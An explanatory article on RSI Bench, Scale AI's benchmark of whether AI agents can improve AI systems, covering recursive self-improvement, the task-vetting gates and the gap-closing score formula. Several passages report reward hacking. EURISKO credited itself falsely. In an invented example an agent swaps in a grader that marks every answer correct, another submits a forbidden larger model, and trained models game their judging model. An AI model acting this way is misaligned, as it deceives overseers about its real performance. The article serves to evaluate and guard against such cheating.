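# RSI Bench: Scale AI's test of whether AI agents can improve AI systems

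## What RSI Bench tests and who built it

RSI Bench tests how well AI systems can do the research that goes into building AI systems. Scale Labs, the research arm of the San Francisco company Scale AI, released it on 2 December 2026. Darvin Yi and Advait Gosai, two of the lab's research leads, described it in *Introducing RSI Bench* (2026). It contains 45 research problems from 10 areas of AI development, and Yi and Gosai ran 13 leading models on them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the scores of the working solutions it started from and the best possible scores. Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

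Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems improve the process that builds AI systems, so that each generation is better at producing the next. Such a loop could advance AI much faster than human researchers could alone, and might make it harder for people to keep the resulting systems safe. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets people compare AI systems, including this year's with last year's.

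RSI Bench tests agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, writing code, running it, reading the result and choosing the next step. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers add software, called a harness, that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do noticeably better in one harness than in another.

Every task in RSI Bench starts with a working solution, called the baseline, that the agent has to beat. Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong against an answer key, but research problems often lack one, and even when someone has published a solution, a better one may exist. Yi and Gosai therefore score how far an agent improves on the baseline.

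### Recursive self-improvement, from 1965 to 2026

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the idea's present name.

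The argument leaves out how much each round of improvement adds. Suppose the first round yields a gain of 1 and every later round yields r times the previous gain. If r is one half, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never passes 2. If r is above 1, the gains grow without limit. Only the second case is an explosion, and the passage doesn't establish what r is. *RSI递归自进化* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports the same disagreement in the industry today. Some people expect the first company with a working loop to pull away from its rivals permanently. Others expect an S-shaped curve, with a plateau that new principles could end but more computing power could not.

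虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) starts its history of the field with EURISKO, a 1981 program that revised its own rules of thumb. EURISKO also entered false credits in its own record of which rule had made each discovery, an early case of a system raising its measured success without doing the work. In the 2000s and 2010s, Yudkowsky, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made RSI a central concern of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, language models and AI-assisted coding then brought the idea back into mainstream AI research.

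By 2026, RSI was a corporate goal. OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop on RSI. The term's meaning loosened as it spread. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", and noticed that OpenAI used the term when describing how coding agents speed up its own research staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a much narrower definition, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no such system exists yet.

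### Three things under one name

Much of what companies report as progress towards RSI is assisted research, in which people decide what to work on and AI makes them faster. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a loose measure of progress, since a lab can write more code without learning more. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to measure progress more directly in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

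An agent can also improve part of an AI system without help, within limits that people have set. Schmid calls this bounded self-improvement in *Recursive Self-Improvement* and gives the example of an agent that worked for 17 hours, at a computing cost of about $50, to improve the harness around a model called Kimi K3. With the old harness, the model solved 69 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work. With the new one, the same unchanged model solved 79, thanks to better retries, detection of endless loops and handling of running programs.

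The loop in Good's argument also requires the improved system to make the next improvement, and to be better at it than its predecessor was. Schmid points out that the Kimi K3 result gives no evidence on this. A system named AIDE² came closer. It ran for eight days without human attention and produced seven successive improved versions, with gains that carried over to new tasks. But 虎嗅网 found no demonstration that the later versions were better at producing improvements than the earlier ones, and not enough public evidence in September 2026 that any system had met this requirement. The right experiment would give versions one and seven the same system to improve and compare how much each improved it.

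RSI Bench tests a bounded form of self-improvement. An agent receives one component, works on it within a fixed budget of time and computing, and submits the result. The result doesn't change the agent, which starts its next attempt with the same model and harness. The announcement's subtitle, "Measuring Whether AI Agents Can Improve Themselves", therefore slightly overstates what the benchmark tests. Yi and Gosai hypothesize that agents would "at least need to be proficient" at such work before recursive self-improvement could happen. If they are right, low scores are evidence that agents cannot yet improve themselves recursively. High scores would not show that they can, because the benchmark doesn't test the full process.

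### The work the tasks come from

Improving AI involves several quite different jobs. RSI Bench has 10 areas, which follow the order in which a developer builds a language model.

The developer starts with a very large body of data, including text and code, and decides what to keep and in what proportions to mix it. These choices affect what the model learns. The developer also chooses the neural network's architecture, which is how many layers it has, how they connect and how information passes between them.

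Pre-training comes next, and for large models it has traditionally taken most of the computing. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in the data. Each time, the training program measures the error (the loss) and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce it slightly. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer teaches it to do so using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

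Inference is running the finished model. Researchers look for ways to get the same answers faster or with less hardware, or to get better answers from the same weights. Evaluation means building the tests and automatic graders that developers use to check whether a change helped, and a poor grader can misdirect all the other work. Last, if the model will act as an agent, someone has to write its harness.

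RSI Bench tests whether agents can devise architectures and training methods, find better mixtures of data, invent ways to evaluate models, improve inference and build harnesses, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI模型要实现自我改进？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in WIRED magazine. In some tasks, agents work on alignment, looking for better ways to keep future AI systems in line with human intentions. Faster AI self-improvement would be less worrying if alignment research kept pace with it.

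Gains at different stages have different effects. A better harness gets more out of an existing model, as in the Kimi K3 case. A better pre-training method could improve every model a developer later builds with it, so it bears more directly on whether one generation of models can produce a stronger one. The agents also did worst at pre-training, where no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average.

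### The makers and their interests

About 60 AI researchers contributed the 45 tasks. The research leads were Anas Mahmoud, MohammadHossein Rezaei, Mingchen Zhuge, Darvin Yi and Advait Gosai. The senior advisers were Yuan (Emily) Xue, Yunzhong He, Chenguang Wang, Yuandong Tian and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has written since the 1980s about programs that improve their own learning. Tian is a former research director at Meta.

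凤凰网科技 lists contributors from the chip maker Nvidia, Amazon, the AI companies Thinking Machines and Recursive, METR, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. This breadth is a strength, because people who do such research for a living are better placed than a single company's staff to know which problems come up in practice. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models took the top places. The benchmark is also not independent of Scale AI, whose employees reviewed the tasks and published the results.

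Scale AI became known for data labelling, organising people to annotate the images and text used to train other companies' models. It still sells data and evaluation to AI laboratories, and is now moving towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reports that the applications business is on course to overtake the data business within 18 months.

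Scale is also part-owned by Meta, which competes with the firms Scale tests. Meta took a 49% stake in June 2025 and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) recounts. Meta paid $14.3 billion for the shares, which carry no votes. But Wang is now both chairman of Scale and chief AI officer of Meta, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Several customers that compete with Meta paused their business with Scale after the deal. In the week of RSI Bench's release, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that refines models for laboratories including OpenAI and Google, according to Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026).

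Meta's part-ownership of Scale matters partly because Scale Labs publishes more than 20 benchmarks that rank Meta's models alongside those of its competitors. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led one of them, a test of whether agents ask for information they lack. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top places on RSI Bench, so its main result does not favor Meta.

The other reason concerns what Scale sells. Scale AI's plans for 2026 included training models in "more realistic reinforcement learning environments", which are tasks with automatic graders on which models practise. RSI Bench tasks have the same form, and a laboratory that wanted a better score could use more tasks like them. A finding that leading models are weak at AI research therefore also points to a market for Scale's products. This is a good reason to look at how the researchers chose the tasks and scored the attempts, though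 it is not evidence that anyone distorted the results.

### Other projects with similar names

At least four other projects have nearly the same name, and their numbers are easy to confuse. The closest is *RSI-Bench*, with a hyphen, released as version 0.1. Like RSI Bench, it gives an agent a weak baseline and scores the result on hidden data. But its 110 tasks span 15 domains, and most have little to do with building AI, such as laying out bus networks, predicting the stability of proteins and playing 2048. Only eight tasks fall under language-model systems and training.

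Vals AI's *RSI Index* is closer in subject to Scale's benchmark. It compares agents' research on language models with reference results from published work, humans and models. The OpenRSI Foundation plans far larger experiments for its *OpenRSI Index*, which is still a preview. One of its pre-training tasks needs 18,432 H100-hours per run (an H100-hour is one hour on a single Nvidia H100 processor), while RSI Bench allows at most 12.

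OpenAI has an internal measure, also called the RSI Index, which it first reported with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It covers work such as debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so 虎嗅网 warns against reading the score as a pass rate or as percentage progress toward RSI. The score is not comparable with Scale's figures either, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 57.9% is almost twice what the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored on RSI Bench.

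## How a research problem becomes a test task

Researchers proposed hundreds of problems for RSI Bench, and 45 have become tasks so far. Some important problems make poor tests. For example, an agent could not work out in a day how to make language models more honest, and there is no agreed way to score the result.

### What a task needs

The baseline gives the agent something to run and change straight away, and its result is scored as zero. The task also needs a measure with a known best value, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss, because the score is the fraction of the gap between the baseline's result and that best value that the agent closes.

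Some research problems fit these requirements better than others. A set of maths problems has an obvious maximum score, but a program's running time has no obvious minimum, since zero seconds is impossible and nobody knows how close a program could get. Loss on ordinary text can't reach zero either, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. Yi and Gosai accept that the theoretical best "isn't always achievable", so on some tasks even the best possible solution would score below 100.

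The baseline must also leave room for improvement. On one RSI Bench task, it solves 11% of the problems, so an agent can gain up to 89 percentage points. If it solved 97%, agents could gain at most 3 points, and a few lucky answers could decide which agent scored highest.

Compute also limits the choice of problems. Even with the cap of 12 H100-hours per attempt, giving 13 models three attempts at each of 45 tasks takes 1,755 attempts and up to 21,060 H100-hours. A single run of a sample post-training task from the OpenRSI Foundation needs almost as many, 20,864. The cap lets Scale test many models on many problems, but it restricts RSI Bench to research that produces a result at small scale. A method that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one.

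The task's author also has to state what must carry over from the visible data to the hidden test. Suppose an agent improves an automatic grader of English essays, but the hidden essays are in French. If the instructions never mentioned other languages, a low score would reflect a poor task description rather than poor research.

Hidden data matters because visible scores tend to be too high. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Scale benchmark, has both kinds of score for 162 attempts. In 115 of them, the final submission's hidden score was lower than the best visible score the agent had seen while working. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the top scorer is partly selecting for luck. The hidden problems may also have been harder, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

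### Why Scale chose open problems

Scale did not limit the test to problems with known answers and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, though this would have avoided some of these difficulties. A published solution may not be the best one. If the pass mark were the published result, an agent that matched it would get the same credit as one that found something much better. An agent that reproduced the published method from its training data would also pass, but Scale wants to measure "new research ability".

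This makes scores harder to interpret. Closing 30% of a gap could be an excellent result or a poor one, depending on what is possible. The separate *RSI-Bench* project addresses this by marking points along its scale: 0 for the baseline, 0.3 for a reference solution, 0.6 for the best existing solution and 1 for the upper bound. A solution that scores above 0.6 is therefore better than any existing one. Yi and Gosai's announcement gives no such reference points, so a reader can't tell from a score whether the agent did better or worse than a competent researcher would have.

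### What the tasks are about

Yi and Gosai also report results on infrastructure, the systems that training and inference run on. They give the numbers for the task with the 11% baseline but do not say what the task is about.

In one task on *RSI-Bench*'s public list, an agent has to improve the harness around a model that it may not change. In another, the agent has to predict from small training runs how best to spend the computing budget of a larger one. In a third, it has to divide a fixed amount of computing for answering questions among several lines of reasoning.

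Harness building is the area that most clearly builds on Scale's earlier work. Scale had already published two benchmarks on agents that improve other agents, and Yuan Xue, who co-authored both, is a senior adviser on RSI Bench.

### The two earlier benchmarks

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the program of a simpler agent and asked it to improve that program. The coding agent could rewrite the simpler agent's instructions, tools and control logic, but could not replace its model, GPT-4.1 mini. It could test its changes eight times. The researchers repeated this on five sets of problems: general assistance, retail customer service, factual questions, science questions and mathematics. Scale Labs counted 105 runs when it presented the work in March 2026, while the paper's total of 120 includes 15 runs of a rival method, GEPA.

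The best setup raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.61. Most of the gain came from problems where tools help. General assistance rose from 0.07 to 0.26 and customer service from 0.38 to 0.55, while science rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 and mathematics fell from 0.87 to 0.86. Raising the number of tests to 32 made no difference on science and mathematics, probably because a harness can give a model a search tool or a second try but does much less to improve its reasoning. After the first round of changes, the coding agents edited the instructions more than half the time, even where a deeper change to the program might have helped more.

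*VeRO* had two weaknesses that matter for any benchmark of this kind. The researchers did not measure each version often enough to separate real gains from luck, and they could not rule out that a coding agent had found leaked answers.

*HarnessOpt-Bench*, which Scale published in August 2026, used a stricter method. Ursekar and colleagues measured every baseline and every final submission three times, and reported the share of the gap closed, as RSI Bench does. They tested five models, each in three harnesses, on four sets of problems, and ran every combination three times, for 180 runs in all. Claude Opus 5 did best. One of its setups closed 67% of the gap on questions about office documents, but no setup closed more than 28% on command-line work.

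The researchers could confidently rank seven of the 10 possible pairs of models, but the three models in the middle were too close to rank against each other. They also ran older releases of two model families, and the newest release (July 2026) beat the oldest (November 2025) in every comparison.

The improved harnesses were built around a particular model, and when the researchers swapped in a different one, every harness in three of the four problem sets lost part of its gain. This is a limitation for recursive self-improvement, because some of the harness work would have to be redone for each new generation of models.

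### The eight gates

A task is submitted to RSI Bench as a pull request, a proposed addition to a shared collection of code, and must pass eight checks that Scale calls gates. The example below uses an invented task and invented figures to show what each gate is for. The task's author wants agents to improve the post-training of a small model so that it solves more school maths problems.

At **proposal review**, Scale checks the headroom, the budget and the statement of what must carry over to the hidden test. The invented proposal fails. Its baseline already solves 93% of the problems, and one training run takes 10 of the 12 H100-hours, so an agent could try only one idea. The author switches to harder problems, where the baseline solves 40%, and to a smaller model that trains in an hour. The author adds that the hidden problems will cover the same topics in new wording. The review lets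 Scale catch such faults before it pays to build and run the task.

The **static checks** examine the task's files without running them. A program runs 26 format checks, and a language model then reviews the package against 43 criteria, 25 of which block the task if it fails them. Yi and Gosai don't list the criteria. In the invented package, the reviewing model finds that the instructions allow outside training data while a separate rules file forbids it. The format checks missed this contradiction because both files have the right format. If it hadn't been caught, different agents would have worked under different rules.

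The next step is the **no-op check**, in which someone submits the baseline unchanged and the grader must reject it as invalid. An invalid submission scores 0. An unchanged baseline should too, but chance in training can raise its score. When the grader retrains the invented model with the unchanged method, the model solves 43% of the hidden problems instead of 40%, and the grader awards 5 points. The author therefore changes the grader to reject any method identical to the baseline. The same check would expose a grader that ignored the submission and scored some other file by mistake.

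**Baseline calibration** then measures how much the baseline's score varies by chance. Scale reruns the baseline on the hidden test and records the mean and spread. In the invented example, ten runs score between 38% and 44%, with a mean of 41%. The author moves the zero point to 41%, and readers can see from the spread that a submission scoring 44% may just have been lucky.

With only one baseline run, a lucky result would lower every model's score on the task, and an unlucky one would raise it. Even three runs leave noticeable uncertainty. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the baseline for office documents averaged 34.1% over three rounds, with a standard error of 2.3 points. An error of that size would shift a score near the baseline by about 3.5 points on RSI Bench's scale. For comparison, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about an AI model's attempt to speed up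 image classifier training, reports 200 reruns of the model's solution.

In the **anti-cheat trials**, agents try to break the grader instead of doing the task, and Scale treats any trick that works as a defect to fix. On the invented task, an agent finds that the grader loads a marking program from the folder of submitted files. The agent replaces it with a program that marks every answer correct, and scores 100. The task's author then gives the grader its own copy of the marking program. Without this fix, a cheating agent might have received the top score.

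These trials can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain, and a stronger agent may later find some that today's agents missed. Ursekar and colleagues call their own benchmark "hack-resistant, not hackproof".

Agents make their first serious attempts at the task in the **agent trials**. Four frontier agents make three attempts each under the real budget, which can take up to 144 H100-hours. Five of the 12 attempts at the invented task crash because the sandbox blocks a piece of software from connecting to the internet. If such a crash went unnoticed, it would look like poor research ability. The author removes the software, and the changed task has to go through the gates again. In the second round, the four agents close an average of 6%, 14%, 22% and 45% of the gap.

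In the **trajectory review**, a model checks the record of every trial for rule-breaking before the score counts. The agent's 45% was the average of three attempts, which had closed 26%, 28% and 81%. In the 81% attempt, the agent had submitted a larger model that was in the sandbox for another purpose, though the rules required the small one. The hidden test could not detect this because the larger model's answers were correct. Scale discards the attempt, and the agent's average falls to 27%.

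This fault is common outside invented examples. When Scale Labs tested 16 AI systems on clinical cases in August 2026, up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an explicitly prohibited investigation. The post on the image classifier also describes an audit after the run that separated legitimate improvements from those that exploited the wording of the task.

In the **human review**, two of Scale's researchers confirm that the instructions are clear, that leading models still struggle with the task, and that better models score higher on it. The invented task passes, with the four agents closing an average of 6%, 14%, 22% and 27% of the gap. If all four had closed 95%, or all four about 20%, it would probably have failed, because running it would use computing time without helping to compare models.

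### Why low scores are partly built in

The human review has a large effect on the results. Suppose researchers propose 100 sound tasks, and the best agent closes 80% of the gap on 40 of them and 20% on the other 60. Its average is 44%. If reviewers then reject the 40 tasks as too easy, the average falls to 20%, although the agent has not changed. Some of the difference between 29.7% and 100% on RSI Bench comes from this kind of selection. Yi and Gosai do not report how agents did on the tasks that Scale rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate how much.

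Dropping easy tasks is still sensible. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, another Scale Labs benchmark, the top three models had reached 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.1% by October 2026, with error margins of 0.4 to 0.5 points. That benchmark can no longer rank the best models or measure their further progress.

Selection also affects comparisons between models. If Scale removes tasks on which all the agents do equally well, the remaining tasks exaggerate the differences between them. Reviewers also need some prior idea of which models are stronger to judge whether a task separates them from weaker ones. A task could look faulty because a supposedly weak model won, so the benchmark may favor the ranking people already expected. Yi and Gosai do not name the four trial agents, but if those agents are among the 13 models, they may be at a disadvantage because Scale kept tasks they did poorly on.

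The choice of baseline matters at least as much, and the best evidence comes from Scale's own earlier work, *HarnessOpt-Bench*. Ursekar and colleagues reran two of their problem sets with starting harnesses of different quality. On general assistance, agents closed 31% of the gap on average when they started from a stub that scored zero, 16% when the starting harness scored 47.5%, and only 2% when it scored 59.6%. On command-line work, the share also fell as the starting harness improved, from 31% to 13% to 2%.

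RSI Bench measures the share of the gap to make tasks with different baselines comparable. These results suggest that it does so badly, since the first improvements to a crude program are much easier to find than the last improvements to a good one. Every agent will therefore score lower when the baseline is polished than when it is careless. The average of 29.7% is hard to interpret in absolute terms without knowing how good the 45 baselines are.

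Scale plans to add tasks and release new versions. If every new task has to be hard for the models of its day, the average could stay near 30% for years while agents improve a lot. To measure progress, Scale would have to keep running new models on the old tasks.

Another kind of selection has the opposite effect. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that benchmarks of AI research are limited to "narrow, verifiable tasks", the kind on which agents have been making progress. RSI Bench gives the agent a question, a baseline and a measure of success. A researcher often has to find all three, and a benchmark that included this work might produce lower scores. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

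### What a reviewing model might miss

Models do much of the reviewing in the eight gates because the workload is large. Twelve trials for each of 45 tasks produce 540 trajectories, before counting repeats, and each may record hours of work. One model checks the package against the 43 criteria, and another reads the trajectories. *RSI-Bench* relies more on people. Its final reviewer reads one full trajectory per task and checks whether the score rose for a real reason.

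In September 2026, Scale Labs described training runs in which the judging model kept giving higher scores while the true quality of the work declined, because the model in training had learned to produce work that the judge scored highly. Task authors have a similar but weaker incentive to satisfy the reviewing model. An author whose package fails can revise it until that model accepts it, and the final version may satisfy the 43 criteria without being a good task.

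Rule-breaking is hard to spot for a different reason. A reviewing model can easily catch an agent opening a forbidden file, but it may mistake a subtle statistical shortcut for a clever idea, especially if it is similar to the agent and prone to the same mistakes. Missing a shortcut would make a task look easier than it is, and wrongly flagging legitimate work would make it look harder.

The two human reviewers provide some protection, though Yi and Gosai do not say how many trajectories the reviewers read. Scale could measure the problem directly by planting faults in some packages and violations in some trajectories, then counting how many the reviewing models caught, but the announcement reports no such test.

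## How an attempt is run and scored

Each of the 13 models attempts every task three times. In each attempt, the agent receives its materials, experiments with them and submits a solution. Scale then scores the solution on data that the agent has never seen.

### What the agent receives

The agent gets written instructions and rules, code, data, models, the baseline, and a validation script that measures a solution on data the agent can see. It works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a fixed allowance of time and processors. The largest allowance is 12 H100-hours, which could mean 12 hours on one H100 processor or an hour and a half on eight.

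The allowance stops an agent from winning just by training longer than its rivals. Such a limit is only reliable if the agent can't switch it off. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues kept the budget controls, the hidden data and the login details for outside services outside the agent's sandbox, so the limits held even if the agent ignored its instructions.

Yi and Gosai don't state a limit on computing for the agent's own thinking. They ran all 13 models at high to maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it acts. The effort setting can make a large difference. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithms of 10 research projects. In the one harness that offered every setting, the median number of measurements an agent made rose from 4 at the lowest effort to 16 at the highest.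 The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.204, on a scale where 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is the best possible.

The harness also affects a model's score, and Yi and Gosai ran each model in only one. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 38% of the gap on a set of research questions in a simple harness that all the models shared, but only 11% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. On general assistance, it did better in Codex, closing 45% of the gap compared with 37% in the shared harness. An RSI Bench score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and a different harness might have raised or lowered it.

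### Experimenting on visible data

The agent then edits the solution, trains or runs it, and checks the result with the validation script as often as it likes. In one *HarnessOpt-Bench* run, Claude Opus 5 had to improve a harness of about 130 lines that answered questions about office documents. It tested the starting harness on some of the visible problems, then wrote a version that researched each question three times in parallel and merged the answers. Later versions repaired badly formatted tool calls, added notes on how to read the documents' tables, and raised the number of parallel attempts to four, five and six. Claude Opus 5 submitted the version with the best validation score.

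Validation scores can mislead an agent because the same solution may score differently each time. Qwen 3.8 Max ran into this problem on a task from Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* that involved improving an automatic judge of web applications. After identical harnesses got noticeably different scores, it began testing unchanged copies alongside its new versions to see how much of any difference was due to chance. It rejected several changes that had first looked like improvements.

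Frequent checking makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a solution, each of which would solve exactly half of all possible problems, and tests each version on 200 visible problems. Chance will give the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points around 50%, and the luckiest of the 20 versions will typically score about 57%. If the agent submits that version, its apparent gain of 7 points will be due entirely to chance.

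Ursekar and colleagues let their agents request at most 100 evaluations on each of two sets of visible problems, and go through each set at most four times. The agents saw the result for every problem in one set, which helped them find faults, but only the total for the other, which made it harder to tailor a solution to particular problems. RSI Bench sets no such limits, but every check that needs a processor uses some of the budget.

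### From the sandbox to the hidden test

An attempt ends when the agent stops or the time runs out, and Scale grades the submission as it stands. An agent that is halfway through a change then may leave a program that doesn't run, so it has to keep a working version ready. To avoid this problem, Vals AI sets aside the last hour of a 24-hour task for preparing the submission.

The agent submits its method, a recipe for reproducing it, and a written summary. The recipe lets other people repeat the work, which could expose a result that depended on a lucky training run or an undisclosed step. The summary can help readers understand what the agent did, but it doesn't affect the score, which comes from the hidden test.

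Scale copies only the submission into a clean grading environment. Altered files, stored answers and background programs stay in the sandbox. For example, changing the validation script to always report 100% would not affect the grade. The clean environment does not protect against a trick inside the submission. The replacement marking program in the earlier invented example would have got through, because the grader loaded it from the folder of submitted files. Scale relies on its anti-cheat trials to find such faults.

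Chi and colleagues are stricter and let only source code leave the sandbox. They run it from the beginning for up to 12 hours to produce a new model, so an agent gets no credit for a model it trained during its own four hours. On one pre-training task, Vals AI retrains each submission three times with different random starting points and uses the middle result. Yi and Gosai require a recipe but do not say on which tasks Scale retrains from it. Where Scale doesn't retrain, a submitted model might be good partly because of luck in training.

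The hidden test measures whether an improvement carries over to new data. For the web-application judge, GPT-6 Astra chose a design that graded applications from their source code. This design looked stronger in development, but on unfamiliar applications it agreed with the human graders only 67.8% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

The hidden test begins only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot see the result and try again, which adds some protection. Chi and colleagues rely heavily on this timing, because on some of their tasks the agent's quick measure and the final one draw on the same body of data. RSI Bench uses the same timing and also keeps the test data hidden.

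Hidden data cannot reveal a flaw that it shares with the visible data. For example, if the longest answer is usually correct in a set of multiple-choice questions, an agent could write a harness that favors long answers. The harness would also do well on the hidden questions if the same person had written them. The statement of what must carry over, which Scale checks at proposal review, can help only if the hidden test varies what it is supposed to vary.

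### The formula

The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the theoretical best that the submission closes:

score = 100 × (result − baseline) ÷ (theoretical best − baseline)

A result equal to the baseline scores 0, and one equal to the theoretical best scores 100. Results worse than the baseline get negative scores, down to −100. Invalid submissions score 0. The same formula works for loss, where lower is better, because an improvement makes both the top and bottom of the fraction negative.

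In Yi and Gosai's example, the baseline solves 11% of a task's problems and the agent reaches 74%. The agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points, so it scores 71 (63 ÷ 89 = 0.71).

The agent in the example scores 71, but it solves 6.7 times as many problems as the baseline, a rise of 573%. A 71% rise would take it from 11% to only 18.8%, which would score about 9. The table compares this task with two invented ones on which an agent also scores 71.

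| Task | Baseline | Theoretical best | Result | Score | Change relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's example, accuracy | 11% | 100% | 74% | 71 | up 573% |
| Invented, accuracy | 80% | 100% | 94.2% | 71 | up 18% |
| Invented, loss | 3.00 | 0 | 0.88 | 71 | down 71% |

GPT-6.2 Astra closed an average of 29.7% of the gap, but some press coverage confused this with a rise over baseline performance. 凤凰网科技, summarizing the WIRED report, wrote that Astra had raised baseline performance by 29.7% and that the strongest model had improved performance by about a third overall. On a task with an 11% baseline, closing 29.7% of the gap would mean solving 37.4% of the problems, more than three times as many as before. On a task with an 80% baseline, it would mean solving 85.9%, a relative rise of about 7%. A 29.7% rise over that baseline would be impossible because it would take accuracy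 to 104%.

When a task measures accuracy, the score is the share of the baseline's errors that the agent removed. In Scale's example, the baseline gets 89 of every 100 problems wrong and the agent gets 26 wrong, which is 71% fewer. The 29.7% score is an average over 45 tasks, so a model could reach it by closing about 30% of the gap on every task, or by closing 90% on a third of the tasks and none on the rest.

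### Scores below zero

Agents' changes often make results worse. In *AI4AI-Bench*, 124 of 290 attempts scored below the original algorithm, including some that returned no usable model. How a benchmark treats such attempts can change its averages considerably.

On RSI Bench, the penalty for a worse result depends on the baseline. If a hypothetical baseline solves 11% of the problems, the worst possible result is 0%, which scores 100 × (−11 ÷ 89), or about −12. If the baseline instead solves 80%, a fall to 60% scores −100, because the agent lost 20 points and could have gained at most 20. An agent can reach the floor of −100 on an accuracy task only if the baseline is at least 50%.

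Without a floor, a single bad attempt could outweigh many good ones. On the task with the 80% baseline, a fall to 0% would score −400. Loss has no upper limit, so a training run that goes badly wrong could produce a negative score of any size. In one *AI4AI-Bench* attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to improve a model that picks the better of two answers, and the model's score fell from 74.9 to 38.3, below the 50 that guessing would have scored. RSI Bench's formula would give this attempt −146, which the floor would raise to −100.

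The floor can give reckless submissions a positive average score even when their average accuracy is below the baseline. If the baseline solves 80% of the problems, and an agent has an idea that gives 95% three times out of four and 0% otherwise, the idea's average accuracy is about 71%. But the successes would score 75 and the failures −100, for an average of about 31. Without the floor, the average would be about −44.

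An invalid submission scores 0, which is better than the negative score for a harmful one. Suppose a model makes three attempts at a task, scoring 40 and −20 on the first two and making an invalid submission on the third. Its average is (40 − 20 + 0) ÷ 3, or 6.7. If the second submission had also been invalid, the average would have been 13.3. An agent whose solution is likely to be harmful would therefore probably score higher by submitting the unchanged baseline, which the grader rejects as invalid and scores 0.

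Other tests score attempts differently. Chi and colleagues give 0 to an attempt that returns no model and 0.1 to one that matches the original algorithm, so returning nothing always loses points. Vals AI gives 0 to any result at or below the baseline. On its post-training task, GPT-5.5 started with a model that scored 35.4% on questions about finance and submitted one that scored 1.5%. Vals AI gave this 0, the same as no change, while RSI Bench's formula would give about −52.

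Whether negative scores are fair depends on how people would use the agent. A laboratory that tested every submission would discard the harmful ones and keep the baseline, losing only computing time, so a harmful submission would be no worse than an invalid one. In a loop that ran without people, a harmful change might go straight into the next system, so an agent's ability to recognise its own failures would matter much more. RSI Bench's rule suits the second case better, which is closer to recursive self-improvement.

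### When the best score is out of reach

Some scores are much lower because the theoretical best, as Yi and Gosai warn, "isn't always achievable." In a hypothetical pre-training task, the baseline has a loss of 3.00 and the target is zero, but no method can get below 2.70 because some of the text is unpredictable. An agent that reaches 2.85 has made half of the possible progress, but it scores 5 because it has closed only 0.15 of a gap of 3.00. The best possible loss, 2.70, would score 10.

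On a task like this, an agent can lose ten times as many points as it can gain. A perfect attempt scores 10, one that lets the loss rise to 3.30 scores −10, and one that lets it reach 6.00 gets the minimum score, −100.

*AI4AI-Bench* has a real task of this type, in which agents improve a model that generates small molecules. The measure is a form of loss with a target of zero, which would mean predicting every molecule with complete certainty. The original algorithm scored 65.8, and the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 63.7, which closed about 3% of the gap to zero. Nobody can tell from this percentage whether the agent did badly or came close to the lowest achievable loss. In another of the benchmark's tasks, agents train a model to solve puzzles over several moves. Five attempts produced models that solved every puzzle, and these attempts got full marks.

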